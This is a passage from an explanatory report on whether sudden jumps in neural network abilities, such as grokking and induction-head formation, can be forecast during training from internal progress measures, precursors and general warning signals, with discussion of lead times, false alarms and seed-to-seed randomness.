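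### Composing rearrangements

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether the same approach works for other tasks. Their main task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. The rearrangements form what mathematicians call a *group*, and addition modulo 113 combines the elements of a simpler group.

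Chughtai and colleagues could not reuse the measures for modular addition unchanged, because the order of two rearrangements matters, whereas rotations around a circle give the same result in either order. They used representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups using matrices. They found that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic ways to represent its elements as matrices, called irreducible representations, and these take the place of the frequencies. Restricted loss keeps only the outputs that come from the representations the finished network uses, and excluded loss removes those outputs.

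With these new definitions, the same three phases appeared but partly overlapped. Test accuracy again jumped during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, so someone studying another finite group would probably not have to derive the measures again. But which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order depended on the random seed. One network jumped twice because it learned two representations at different times, so a prediction based on an earlier run with a single jump would have been wrong.

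*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't require analyzing the particular task, and reports that they reveal hidden progress in sparse parity, modular addition and group composition. These measures are harder to interpret because they are not tied to the algorithm the network learns.

### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of a solution that they could identify without first dissecting a trained network. They trained transformers on ten standard computing problems, including binary addition and multiplication, graph search, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. No network saw a training example more than once, so, unlike in grokking, the flat periods were not due to memorisation.

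For six of the ten tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as training computation increased, then dropped steeply. For some of these tasks, Naidu and colleagues took intermediate quantities from textbook algorithms, such as the carry digit in addition. They then fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate such a quantity from a network's internal activity. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to networks with random weights.

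In addition and multiplication, the probes could read some of the carry digits before the loss dropped. In breadth-first search, which explores a network of points outwards from a starting point, they could read the queue of points still to visit. Naidu and colleagues call quantities that become readable during the slow period *quiet features*. They found these features by comparing neural networks trained with different amounts of computation and by following single training runs.

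To check whether the networks used these features, the researchers removed each one from the networks' internal activity and measured the loss again. For comparison, they also removed a random direction of activity.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before removal | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry digit | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
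| 16-bit addition | Next digit of the first number | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| 32-bit addition | Next digit of the first number | 0.00000000015 | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry digit | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |

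Removing a feature usually did far more damage than removing a random direction, which is good evidence that the networks used it. One exception was in 16-bit addition, where the probe could read the next digit of the first number but removing that feature made no difference. The addition networks had already mastered the task, since their losses before removal were tiny. The test therefore shows that finished networks depend on these features, but leaves open whether the features caused the jump.

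Quiet features depend less on hindsight than the other measures described so far, because anyone who knew the textbook algorithm could have chosen the carry digit before training began. They would still be hard to use to predict when the loss will drop. Some became readable only during or after the drop, and they did not always appear in the order the algorithm needs them. Many also became harder to read again in the networks with the most training. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these networks may have switched to another way of representing the same information, but did not investigate this.

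### What can be learned by looking back

These experiments are strong evidence that networks can make real progress while their scores are flat. In modular addition and group composition, researchers identified the network's algorithm and showed that the finished network fails without it. Excluded loss rose before the jump, which would be hard to explain if the network had found the algorithm by luck at the moment of the jump.

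They provide much less evidence that anyone could have used this progress as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say researchers need to test early-warning signals on outcomes that are still unknown before people can rely on them.

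Looking back also makes it easy to study only the networks that succeeded. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 networks to judge whether two whole numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). Only 177 had reached 95% accuracy on new examples by the end of training, and only 105 of those had the long flat period and sharp rise that the study required. This selection made sense for studying how grokking works, but finding out how often a measure gives a false alarm would also require calculating it for the 823 networks that didn't reach 95%. Nanda and colleagues did one check of this kind, on a network trained without weight decay. It never grokked, and its excluded loss didn't rise, so the measure gave no false alarm.

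Lin and Wang also adapted the older measures to their own task and tried them on four networks that did grok. Restricted loss stayed flat for thousands of epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The overall movement of the weights levelled off early in training, and the internal signal for the correct rule grew only around the time of the jump. A measure that gives thousands of epochs of warning on one task can therefore give almost none on a very similar-looking task.

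But something had changed inside these networks much earlier. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered the weight decay at different points in training and recorded how much sooner or later the jump came. Early in the flat period, the effects followed no clear pattern. From roughly 4,000 epochs before the jump, stronger weight decay consistently made the jump come sooner and weaker decay delayed it. But they could detect this only by training each altered copy until it jumped. One network required 3,310 copies, and the result was available only after the jump it might have predicted.

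### Using a measure again

Defenders of progress measures can reply that researchers need to discover a measure only once. After someone has reverse-engineered one network that does modular addition, anyone training another can track excluded loss across all 56 frequencies from the first epoch. The first few runs would show roughly what value the measure reaches before the jump, and later runs would test whether that value is reliable.

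This is a good reply for tasks that developers repeatedly train networks to do. None of the original experiments set a threshold using some runs and then tested it on others, but the measures allow it, and researchers have since made scored forecasts of grokking.

The reply is weaker for an ability that no network has yet acquired, because researchers have no finished network to examine. Nanda and colleagues suggest studying small models and using the results to design measures for larger ones. That could work if the small models have a simple version of the ability and the large ones use a similar mechanism. Researchers might also design measures from their knowledge of the task, as Naidu and colleagues did, but a network may solve a problem in a way they did not expect. For modular addition, someone who based probes on the usual method would have looked for the ordinary sum and a check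 on whether it exceeds 112. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used rotations instead of those two steps.

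## Forecasts made before a skill appears in a training run

Two numbers show how useful a progress measure is for forecasting runs with unknown outcomes. *Lead time* is how long before the jump the warning comes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of runs that set off the warning although the ability never appears. Either number is easy to improve by making the other worse. For example, a warning given at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time, while a warning given only once the ability is already appearing will rarely be false.

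The most thoroughly scored forecasts of this kind are about the simple skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Researchers already knew a good deal about how transformers do this.

### Induction heads and the part that forms first

Transformers process text in layers, which contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the heads that continue repeated patterns. If a document has mentioned Ada Lovelace and later reaches "Ada" again, an *induction head* raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

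1. The *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Lovelace" now carries a record that it followed "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches the earlier text for a token that followed "Ada". It finds "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to output it.

The ability to use earlier text to predict later text appears abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models is only 1% to 2% of the way through training.

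One-layer models never made this improvement, as expected if it requires two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that every head could use information about the previous token directly. One-layer models then made the improvement, and deeper models made it earlier than before. This is good evidence that a lack of information about the previous token had been preventing the improvement. The previous-token head is therefore a *precursor*, a structure that forms before an ability and is part of the mechanism behind it.

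### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether this precursor can predict when the skill will appear in individual training runs. Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each word makes certain next words likely and passages sometimes repeat. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 were controls for counting false alarms. They could not acquire the skill, because ten trained on text with no repetition and five had only one layer.

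A model counted as having the skill once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 in two consecutive tests. A drop of 2 corresponds to giving the right token about seven times as much probability. The thirty models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared three signals that might have predicted which models would get there first. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a signal ranks the runs in exactly the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true order.

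| Signal | Rank correlation with when the skill appeared | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head reaches a set strength | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below the best threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, partial success at copying | −0.03 | None |

The precursor's lead time ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps, about 15% of the time the skill took to appear. Howe gave the loss the advantage of a threshold chosen with hindsight, and it ranked the runs equally well. But it detected the jump as it happened, and in the worst case it crossed the threshold 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, but reported that this was a mistake because a signal can correlate well and still arrive too late to be a warning.

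The third result suggests that testing for weak versions of an ability is a poor way to predict when the full ability will appear. The models got slightly better at copying before the jump, but how early this happened was unrelated to when the jump came.

Howe next used 15 of the runs to estimate that a prediction window had to be 300 steps wide to contain about 90% of outcomes. Windows of that width contained the true date in all 15 remaining runs. Without the precursor, a forecaster who knew only the outcomes of all 30 runs would have needed a 1,750-step window to cover them.

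Howe then fixed the whole rule, recorded it in a public code repository, and applied it once to new runs with different settings. The rule was that the skill would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor reached its threshold. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each included only three controls.

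### A ratio instead of a fixed delay

The fixed delay of about 975 steps worked only because those changes had left the overall pace of training about the same. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the number of texts used for each update, made it 2.35 times as long.

However, the delay was roughly proportional to the total time before the skill appeared. Across 80 runs in which the time to the skill varied threefold, the precursor appeared at a median of 0.843 of that time, with a range from 0.739 to 0.898. Multiplying the precursor's time by about 1.19 therefore estimates when the skill will appear. Howe found this ratio after seeing the data, then tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. In all five, the skill appeared at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the precursor's time, as predicted.

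This test is less demanding than the earlier ones. If the precursor appears at step 5,500, the window runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is more than four times as wide as the original 300 steps and covers most of the variation between seeds in the first experiment. The window is still useful to someone using an unfamiliar learning rate, who might not otherwise know whether the skill will appear at step 6,000 or step 18,000. Several runs with the same settings can give a much more precise rule.

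The forecasts don't require a law for how the precursor's strength will grow. Howe extrapolates from earlier runs, in which both the precursor and the skill appeared, to a run in which only the precursor has appeared. This avoids extending a curve to an unknown threshold, but it requires earlier runs in which the skill appeared.

### When the precursor forms for another reason

The controls in the first experiment gave no false alarms because their previous-token heads never formed. Howe had expected them to form anyway. In that language, unless passages repeat, the previous word adds no information about the next word beyond what the current word gives.

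Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous word also helps to predict the next one, so that a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. In ten runs where the model could not acquire the copying skill, the precursor reached its threshold every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the rule that had previously performed well gave a false alarm in each run.

A combined rule solved the problem by giving a warning only when the previous-token head had formed and the model also showed some early success at copying in the same test. Neither signal was reliable alone, since early copying briefly gave a spurious signal in two runs. Together they gave no false alarms in the blocked runs in either language. The rule put ten runs that acquired the skill in the second language in perfect order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

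The combined rule produced no false alarms in a total of 33 controls, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 9%. The second language also shows that the rate depends on the choice of controls. A rule can raise no false alarms on networks that make no progress, yet raise one on every network that builds part of the mechanism and then stops.

Howe found the same difficulty in 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and others on recognising handwritten digits. In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than those that did generalise showed before their sudden improvement.

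The digit runs revealed a different weakness in the forecasts, which became less reliable when the training recipe changed. In ordinary runs, both the overall size of a network's weights, called the *weight norm*, and a forecaster that combined several signals gave useful warnings. The combined forecaster had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. Howe then tested both on runs with altered training recipes, including some that held the weight norm at a level where ordinary networks never generalised. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero, and the combined forecaster's performance fell even more. The combined forecaster had learned to avoid false alarms by giving warnings only when conditions looked normal, so it gave none when an unusual network was about to generalise.

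A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave warnings, 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. The best fix combined this measure with a range of weight norms that earlier research had found to allow grokking. The combined rule gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no jumps. Howe concludes that knowledge of the mechanism carries over to new conditions better than thresholds fitted to old data. The results support this, although they cover few kinds of changed conditions.

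### Dating induction heads from the training settings

For induction heads, a forecaster can estimate the date before training even starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on ordinary English text with many different batch sizes *B* and context sizes *C*. The context size is the number of tokens in each text the model trains on. They found that the number of updates before induction heads start to form is about

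e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the predicted jump comes after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With larger batches, it comes after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size, for example, moves it to about 2,160 updates, or 71 million tokens.

Model size did not significantly affect when the skill appeared. The correlation between predicted and observed dates was 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds, the dates changed little.

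The formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings, so unlike the precursor, it cannot explain why one of Howe's thirty models acquired the skill 1,750 steps before another. The formula can give a rough date without any measurements from the run, and the precursor can then refine that date during the run.

The formula also doesn't predict whether induction heads will form at all. In the experiments, they never appeared in models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer, even after a billion tokens. The formula would predict that they form after about 9 million tokens for a batch of 16 such texts. Aoyama and colleagues found that whether the heads form depends on the data, especially how often pairs of words repeat within a text and how reliably the first word of a pair predicts the second.

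### Critical slowing down

Most abilities have no known precursor, so a signal that worked for any sudden change would be far more useful than one tied to a particular ability. The best-known candidate comes from ecology and climate science, where researchers want to know whether a lake or an ice sheet is close to a tipping point.

Some systems sit in a stable state and return to it after small disturbances. At a distance *x* from that state, such a system returns at a rate of λ*x*, where λ is called the recovery rate. As conditions approach certain kinds of tipping point, λ falls to zero and the system takes longer and longer to recover, which is called *critical slowing down*.

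Scientists can often detect it without disturbing the system themselves, because random shocks do so all the time. Suppose one shock arrives per unit of time. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + shock, where *a* = e^(−λ)

The number *a* is the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between the system's state at one time and its state one unit later. The variance *v* of the state must satisfy *v* = *a*²*v* + σ², where σ² is the variance of the shocks, which gives

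*v* = σ² / (1 − *a*²)

As λ falls towards zero, *a* rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit.

| Recovery rate λ | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Autocorrelation | Variance, if the shocks have variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

In a simple case, the recovery rate can be used to forecast when a system will tip. Suppose the system's state, *x*, changes at the rate μ − *x*², where μ stands for outside conditions. It has a stable state at *x* = √μ, which disappears when μ falls below zero. Near that state, the system recovers from small disturbances at the rate 2√μ, the square of which is 4μ. If conditions worsen at a steady pace, the squared recovery rate falls in a straight line, and a forecaster can extend that line to zero to estimate the date. A random shock may tip the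 system earlier.

Many abrupt changes give no such warning. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of tipping. Slowing down occurs when a stable state gradually loses its stability. It may be weak or absent when a large random shock pushes the system out of a state that is still stable, or when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up.

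Even when the first kind of tipping is approaching, the measured quantity may not show the signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a system with a position and a velocity. The position shows critical slowing down, but the autocorrelation of the velocity settles at a value that depends only on friction and the time between measurements. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that the usual signals can be absent in fairly simple ecological models. Predicting whether a collapse will give a warning requires detailed knowledge of its mathematics, which they say often becomes available only after the collapse.

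False alarms are also common. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never have a sudden transition. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found that the signals were of limited use in real lakes, a standard example of systems with tipping points.

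Studies that start from known collapses and look backwards can make such signals seem much more reliable than they are. Suppose a signal appears before 90% of collapses and also in 20% of systems that stay stable. A study that includes only collapses will report a 90% success rate. But if only 50 of 1,000 systems collapse, the signal will appear in 45 of them and in 190 stable ones, so about four out of five warnings will be false. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* similarly notes that researchers running simulations assess the signals after the fact, while someone managing a bird population doesn't know whether it is about to crash.

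Studying only systems that collapsed can even create a false warning signal. Among many identical systems in unchanging conditions, a few may tip over because they happen to receive several shocks in the same direction. The force pulling a system back is weaker near the tipping point, so these few will linger there and their records will show rising autocorrelation. Someone who studied only these records would find a warning of approaching instability, although the systems' stability never changed.

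It is also doubtful whether the theory applies to neural networks, because a network in training isn't usually in a stable state that slowly weakens. In the idealised parity network with weights that follow 1/(1 − *t*), a small disturbance to a relevant weight grows faster and faster instead of fading, so there is no recovery to slow down. The variance of a network's loss may also rise simply because its developers changed the learning rate or batch size.

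### General-purpose signals in neural networks

Researchers have tried many other general signals on neural networks, mostly to predict grokking. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), using oscillations in the training loss. In one of their runs, the network memorised its training examples in under 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalise. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, then compared the strength of the oscillations in the first 400 steps with accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. The two varied similarly, which suggests a developer could stop unpromising runs early.

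The oscillations indicate at most whether grokking will happen, not when. Notsawo and colleagues also note that a high learning rate strengthens the oscillations without causing grokking. Because they compared runs with different settings, the oscillations may partly reflect those settings, which the developer already knows.

*Spectral* signals describe how a network's activity or weights are distributed over different directions. For example, a weight matrix might act strongly in a few directions or about equally in many. *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Howe, Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derives signals of this kind, including one modelled on heat capacity in physics, and tests them on four kinds of sudden transition. The paper does not report lead times or false alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how useful the signals would be as warnings.

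Howe's own results are a reason for caution. One spectral measure, which needed no knowledge of the right answers, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning and passed a validation test. Howe then fixed the criteria and tested the measure on new runs, where it gave false alarms in networks that could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had altered, and those alterations also affected when grokking happened.

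Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) did report false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities that a transformer gave to the right answers on 100 training examples of modular addition. For each short stretch of training, they fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities changed and measured the rule's error. The error tended to rise around the time of grokking. They tested several alarm thresholds on 17 new runs, five of which grokked. The last column below is derived from their results.

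| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms followed by grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reaches 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| Error stays above 10 times its baseline for two stretches | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| Error reaches 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

29% of the runs grokked, so an alarm from the first rule was almost uninformative, and an alarm from either of the other two raised the chance of grokking only to 40%. The second rule, which Wang and colleagues had chosen before the test, had a median lead time of 1,068 steps, but because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval was 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the same rule failed to predict any grokking.

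The same signal is good at ranking runs. In a random pair of one grokking and one non-grokking run, the grokking run has the higher alarm score about 93% of the time, so the signal contains information about which runs grok. But someone watching a single run has no other run to compare it with. They have to decide whether its current score is high enough to predict grokking, which requires a threshold that works for every seed.

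Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment resembling a test for critical slowing down. They added a small random disturbance to networks at different points in training. When the linear rule's error was high, the disturbed network strayed about three times as far from its original course. This is some evidence that networks are unusually sensitive around the time of grokking, though the researchers measured how far the networks strayed shortly afterwards, not how long they took to recover.

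Other signals come before grokking but also appear without it. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over different directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all ten seeds, this measure fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps. However, it also fell in networks of another design that never grokked.

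They went further than most by proposing a formula for the time remaining, in which *H* is the current value of the measure and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants fitted to data:

time remaining = *C*₁ × (*H* − 0.609)^1.65 + *C*₂

The formula forecasts grokking an average of 12,370 steps ahead, with a 95% prediction interval of 6,000 steps in either direction. That is precise enough to decide whether to continue a run, but the margin of error is about half the average wait. The formula also assumes that the network will eventually grok.

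Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested a measure more closely related to the mechanism. Networks that have learned modular addition represent numbers as waves, and the measure shows how close each part of a network is to a single pure wave. It rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked. It also rose in all seven that memorised the training examples without generalising, and in five simpler networks trained on random answers. They concluded that it tracks training progress in general, not the approach of grokking.

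Their experiments also show that some measures change much earlier than others. They calculated how evenly the strength of a weight matrix is spread over different directions, much as Truong and colleagues did for a network's activity. This evenness fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking, too late for a warning. In the same 29 networks, restricted loss, the measure derived from the known solution to modular addition, had completed half its fall about 1,970 steps before grokking, although an observer could not have recognised the halfway point at the time.

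Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested one such signal on tasks other than arithmetic. Two copies of a network train on the same two batches of examples in opposite orders, and the signal is how far apart their weights end up, adjusted for the size of the updates. The order matters more where the loss surface is strongly curved. The signal rose before grokking in 11 of 12 runs on a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in all 15 runs on a task about nested brackets. Xu also tested a spectral signal, which came before grokking on the bracket task but after it on the command task.

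Xu reports that at slow learning rates the warning came only 3% to 10% of the way from the start of training to grokking. This is a long lead time, but it predicts the date poorly. If the signal rises at step 1,000, grokking could come anywhere from step 10,000 to about step 33,000. Howe's precursor comes much later in the run and narrows the date far more.

This signal can also give false alarms. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studied it on arithmetic tasks and found that its size could only in retrospect distinguish tasks that led to grokking from those that didn't. The paper suggests that local measurements can detect a network reorganising, but that the outcome may depend on whether a better solution exists elsewhere and on settings such as weight decay.

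Many reported signals have been tested only on runs in which grokking occurs, which is the easier half of the problem. For example, in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay*, Pandey (2026) found that the variance of the scores used by attention heads peaked before grokking in all ten seeds on one task.

### What a developer of large models would still need

Howe states that the induction-head forecasts do not yet apply to the most advanced models. The first obstacle is that most of the abilities developers worry about have no known precursor.

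The second is the need for runs in which the ability fails to appear. Howe could train dozens of small models on one consumer graphics card, but a leading developer may train a model of a given size only once. Howe suggests deliberately blocking the ability in some runs, either by removing the training data it depends on or by using a design that cannot support it. At least some of these runs should give the precursor another reason to form. This seems feasible for small models, but it would be hard to know which data to remove for a broad ability such as hacking, which draws on programming, planning and general knowledge.

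Third, developers usually change the training recipe between models, which can stop a previously working monitor from giving a warning. Howe recommends rechecking the monitor after every change that could alter the pace of learning. Finally, nobody knows why the precursor appears after about 0.84 of the time the skill takes to appear, or whether the ratio is similar for other abilities and designs.

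Larger public models offer some support for the order of events, but not for the ratio. Howe examined saved checkpoints from three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and found that the previous-token head formed first in all of them. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, when the copying skill was still absent. The skill had appeared by the next checkpoint in the comparison, at 21 billion tokens, so we can't tell how much warning the head would have given.

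If the ratio did hold for other abilities, those that appeared later in training would come with longer warnings. In a 100-day training run, forecasters would have about twelve and a half days of notice for an ability that appeared on day 80. They would have between four and eight hours for induction heads, which form after 1% or 2% of training in large models.

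## How much of the timing is chance

All thirty runs in Howe's first experiment acquired the copying skill, and the slowest took only 31% longer than the fastest. For other abilities, the timing can vary much more between runs that differ only in their seed, and some runs never acquire the ability.

### Ten runs of each Pythia model

Pythia is a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained its five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, for a total of ten runs per size including the original. In these runs, the seed also determines the order of the training texts.

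Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the ten runs to find when particular abilities appear. In one test, the model sees a sequence that ends in 9, then the same sequence without the final 9, which it has to supply. They counted a run as having the ability if 9 was its most likely next token at the end of training, then searched for the first checkpoint where this was true.

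Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and the others learned it at widely varying points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten runs succeeded. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

Three other tasks gave similar results: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Even small models learned to repeat words early in training, but many runs with over 100 million parameters still could not do the last task.

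The probability of the right token also rose steeply, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain these jumps. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Some of the variation in timing also comes from the choice of prompt, because the jump came at different times for prompts that tested the same copying skill. Only seven of the ten largest models could copy correctly on every prompt.

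### Attention patterns from a later checkpoint

An attention head has an *attention pattern*, the weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that learning these patterns was what held the abilities back. They tested this by *patching*, which means inserting part of one model's internal activity into another:

1. They took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it, and gave both the same prompt.
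2. In the earlier model, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the later model's pattern, left everything else alone, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head, discarded heads that had only shifted their attention towards the first token, and chose the 16 with the largest effect.
4. They replaced all 16 patterns at once.

Patching several heads in the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance, while patching a single head was much less effective. The earlier model could therefore already use the relevant information, but its heads were not yet attending to the right tokens. In the number test, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy.

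Experiments on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern support this explanation. On one task, models made no progress in 10,000 steps when the sequences were long. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed every attention head towards the correct pattern, the flat period lasted only about 100 steps, however long the sequences were. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had already found that intervening on attention changes how long the flat period lasts.

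Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is likely to find the right pattern sooner. Adding heads sped up learning on their artificial tasks, but they did not test this explanation directly in Pythia. The patching test can't give a warning either, because it needs a checkpoint from after the jump, but it does indicate where to look for a precursor. Gopalani and Hu found that attention patterns improve while performance is still flat.

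### Two groups of runs

Ten runs are too few to show how scores are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, when successful runs suddenly appeared. Three layers seem to be the minimum for this task at the width tested, but most runs failed until the networks were larger, so someone who trained one model per size could easily have overestimated the minimum.

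The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the loss on each answer's worst token, which changes smoothly as the model improves.

Training many large models from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with two models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero, which had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, no copies scored near zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already succeeded consistently at 10%. This shows that chance can matter in a real language model, though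 most of these copies gained or lost the answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

In a third experiment, 80 small models per setting learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Scores clustered around 70% for models with three layers, while most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models therefore applied a rule more consistently, but sometimes it was the wrong one.

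The average over seeds isn't always smooth. In the grammar task, it jumped from near zero to about 80% when the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10%. In a task that involved counting up from one number to another, the share of successful runs fell at first as the networks got wider, even though the successful runs kept improving. So a forecaster has to check that the success rate follows a trend before extending it.

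When each setting is run only once, a jump in the results can also be due to chance. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) first found a plateau followed by a sharp rise as the amount of one kind of training data increased. With three seeds per setting, the plateau disappeared from the average.

### Forecasting many runs and forecasting one

Let *q* be the share of runs that acquire an ability at a given size. The average score over many runs is then

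average = *q* × (average score of successful runs) + (1 − *q*) × (average score of failed runs)

Suppose *q*, the chance that a training run produces the ability, is 30%, and that successful runs score about 90% and failed ones about 2%. The average is 28.4%, but no single run scores near that. A forecaster could predict the average almost perfectly and still not know whether a developer's one flagship model will have the ability, only that the chance is 30%.

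The same problem affects forecasts of the size at which an ability will first appear. In this invented example, a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, the runs are independent, and the forecaster knows the true value of *q* at every size.

| Model size | Share of runs that acquire the ability | Chance that this is the first model to have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% |
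| 3 | 30% | 24% |
| 4 | 60% | 34% |
| 5 | 90% | 20% |

In the remaining 2% of cases, none of the five models has the ability. Although the success rate rises smoothly, the forecaster's best single guess, size 4, is wrong about two times in three.

If five developers each train one model of size 3, the chance that at least one model has the ability is 83%. It can therefore be easier to forecast whether any model will have an ability than whether a particular model will. A developer also can't safely conclude that its model lacks a dangerous ability just because a competitor's similar model lacks it.

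In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *q*. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for *q* is 7% to 65%. If 60 of 200 succeed, it is about 24% to 37%. The forecaster learns very little from a single failure, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%.

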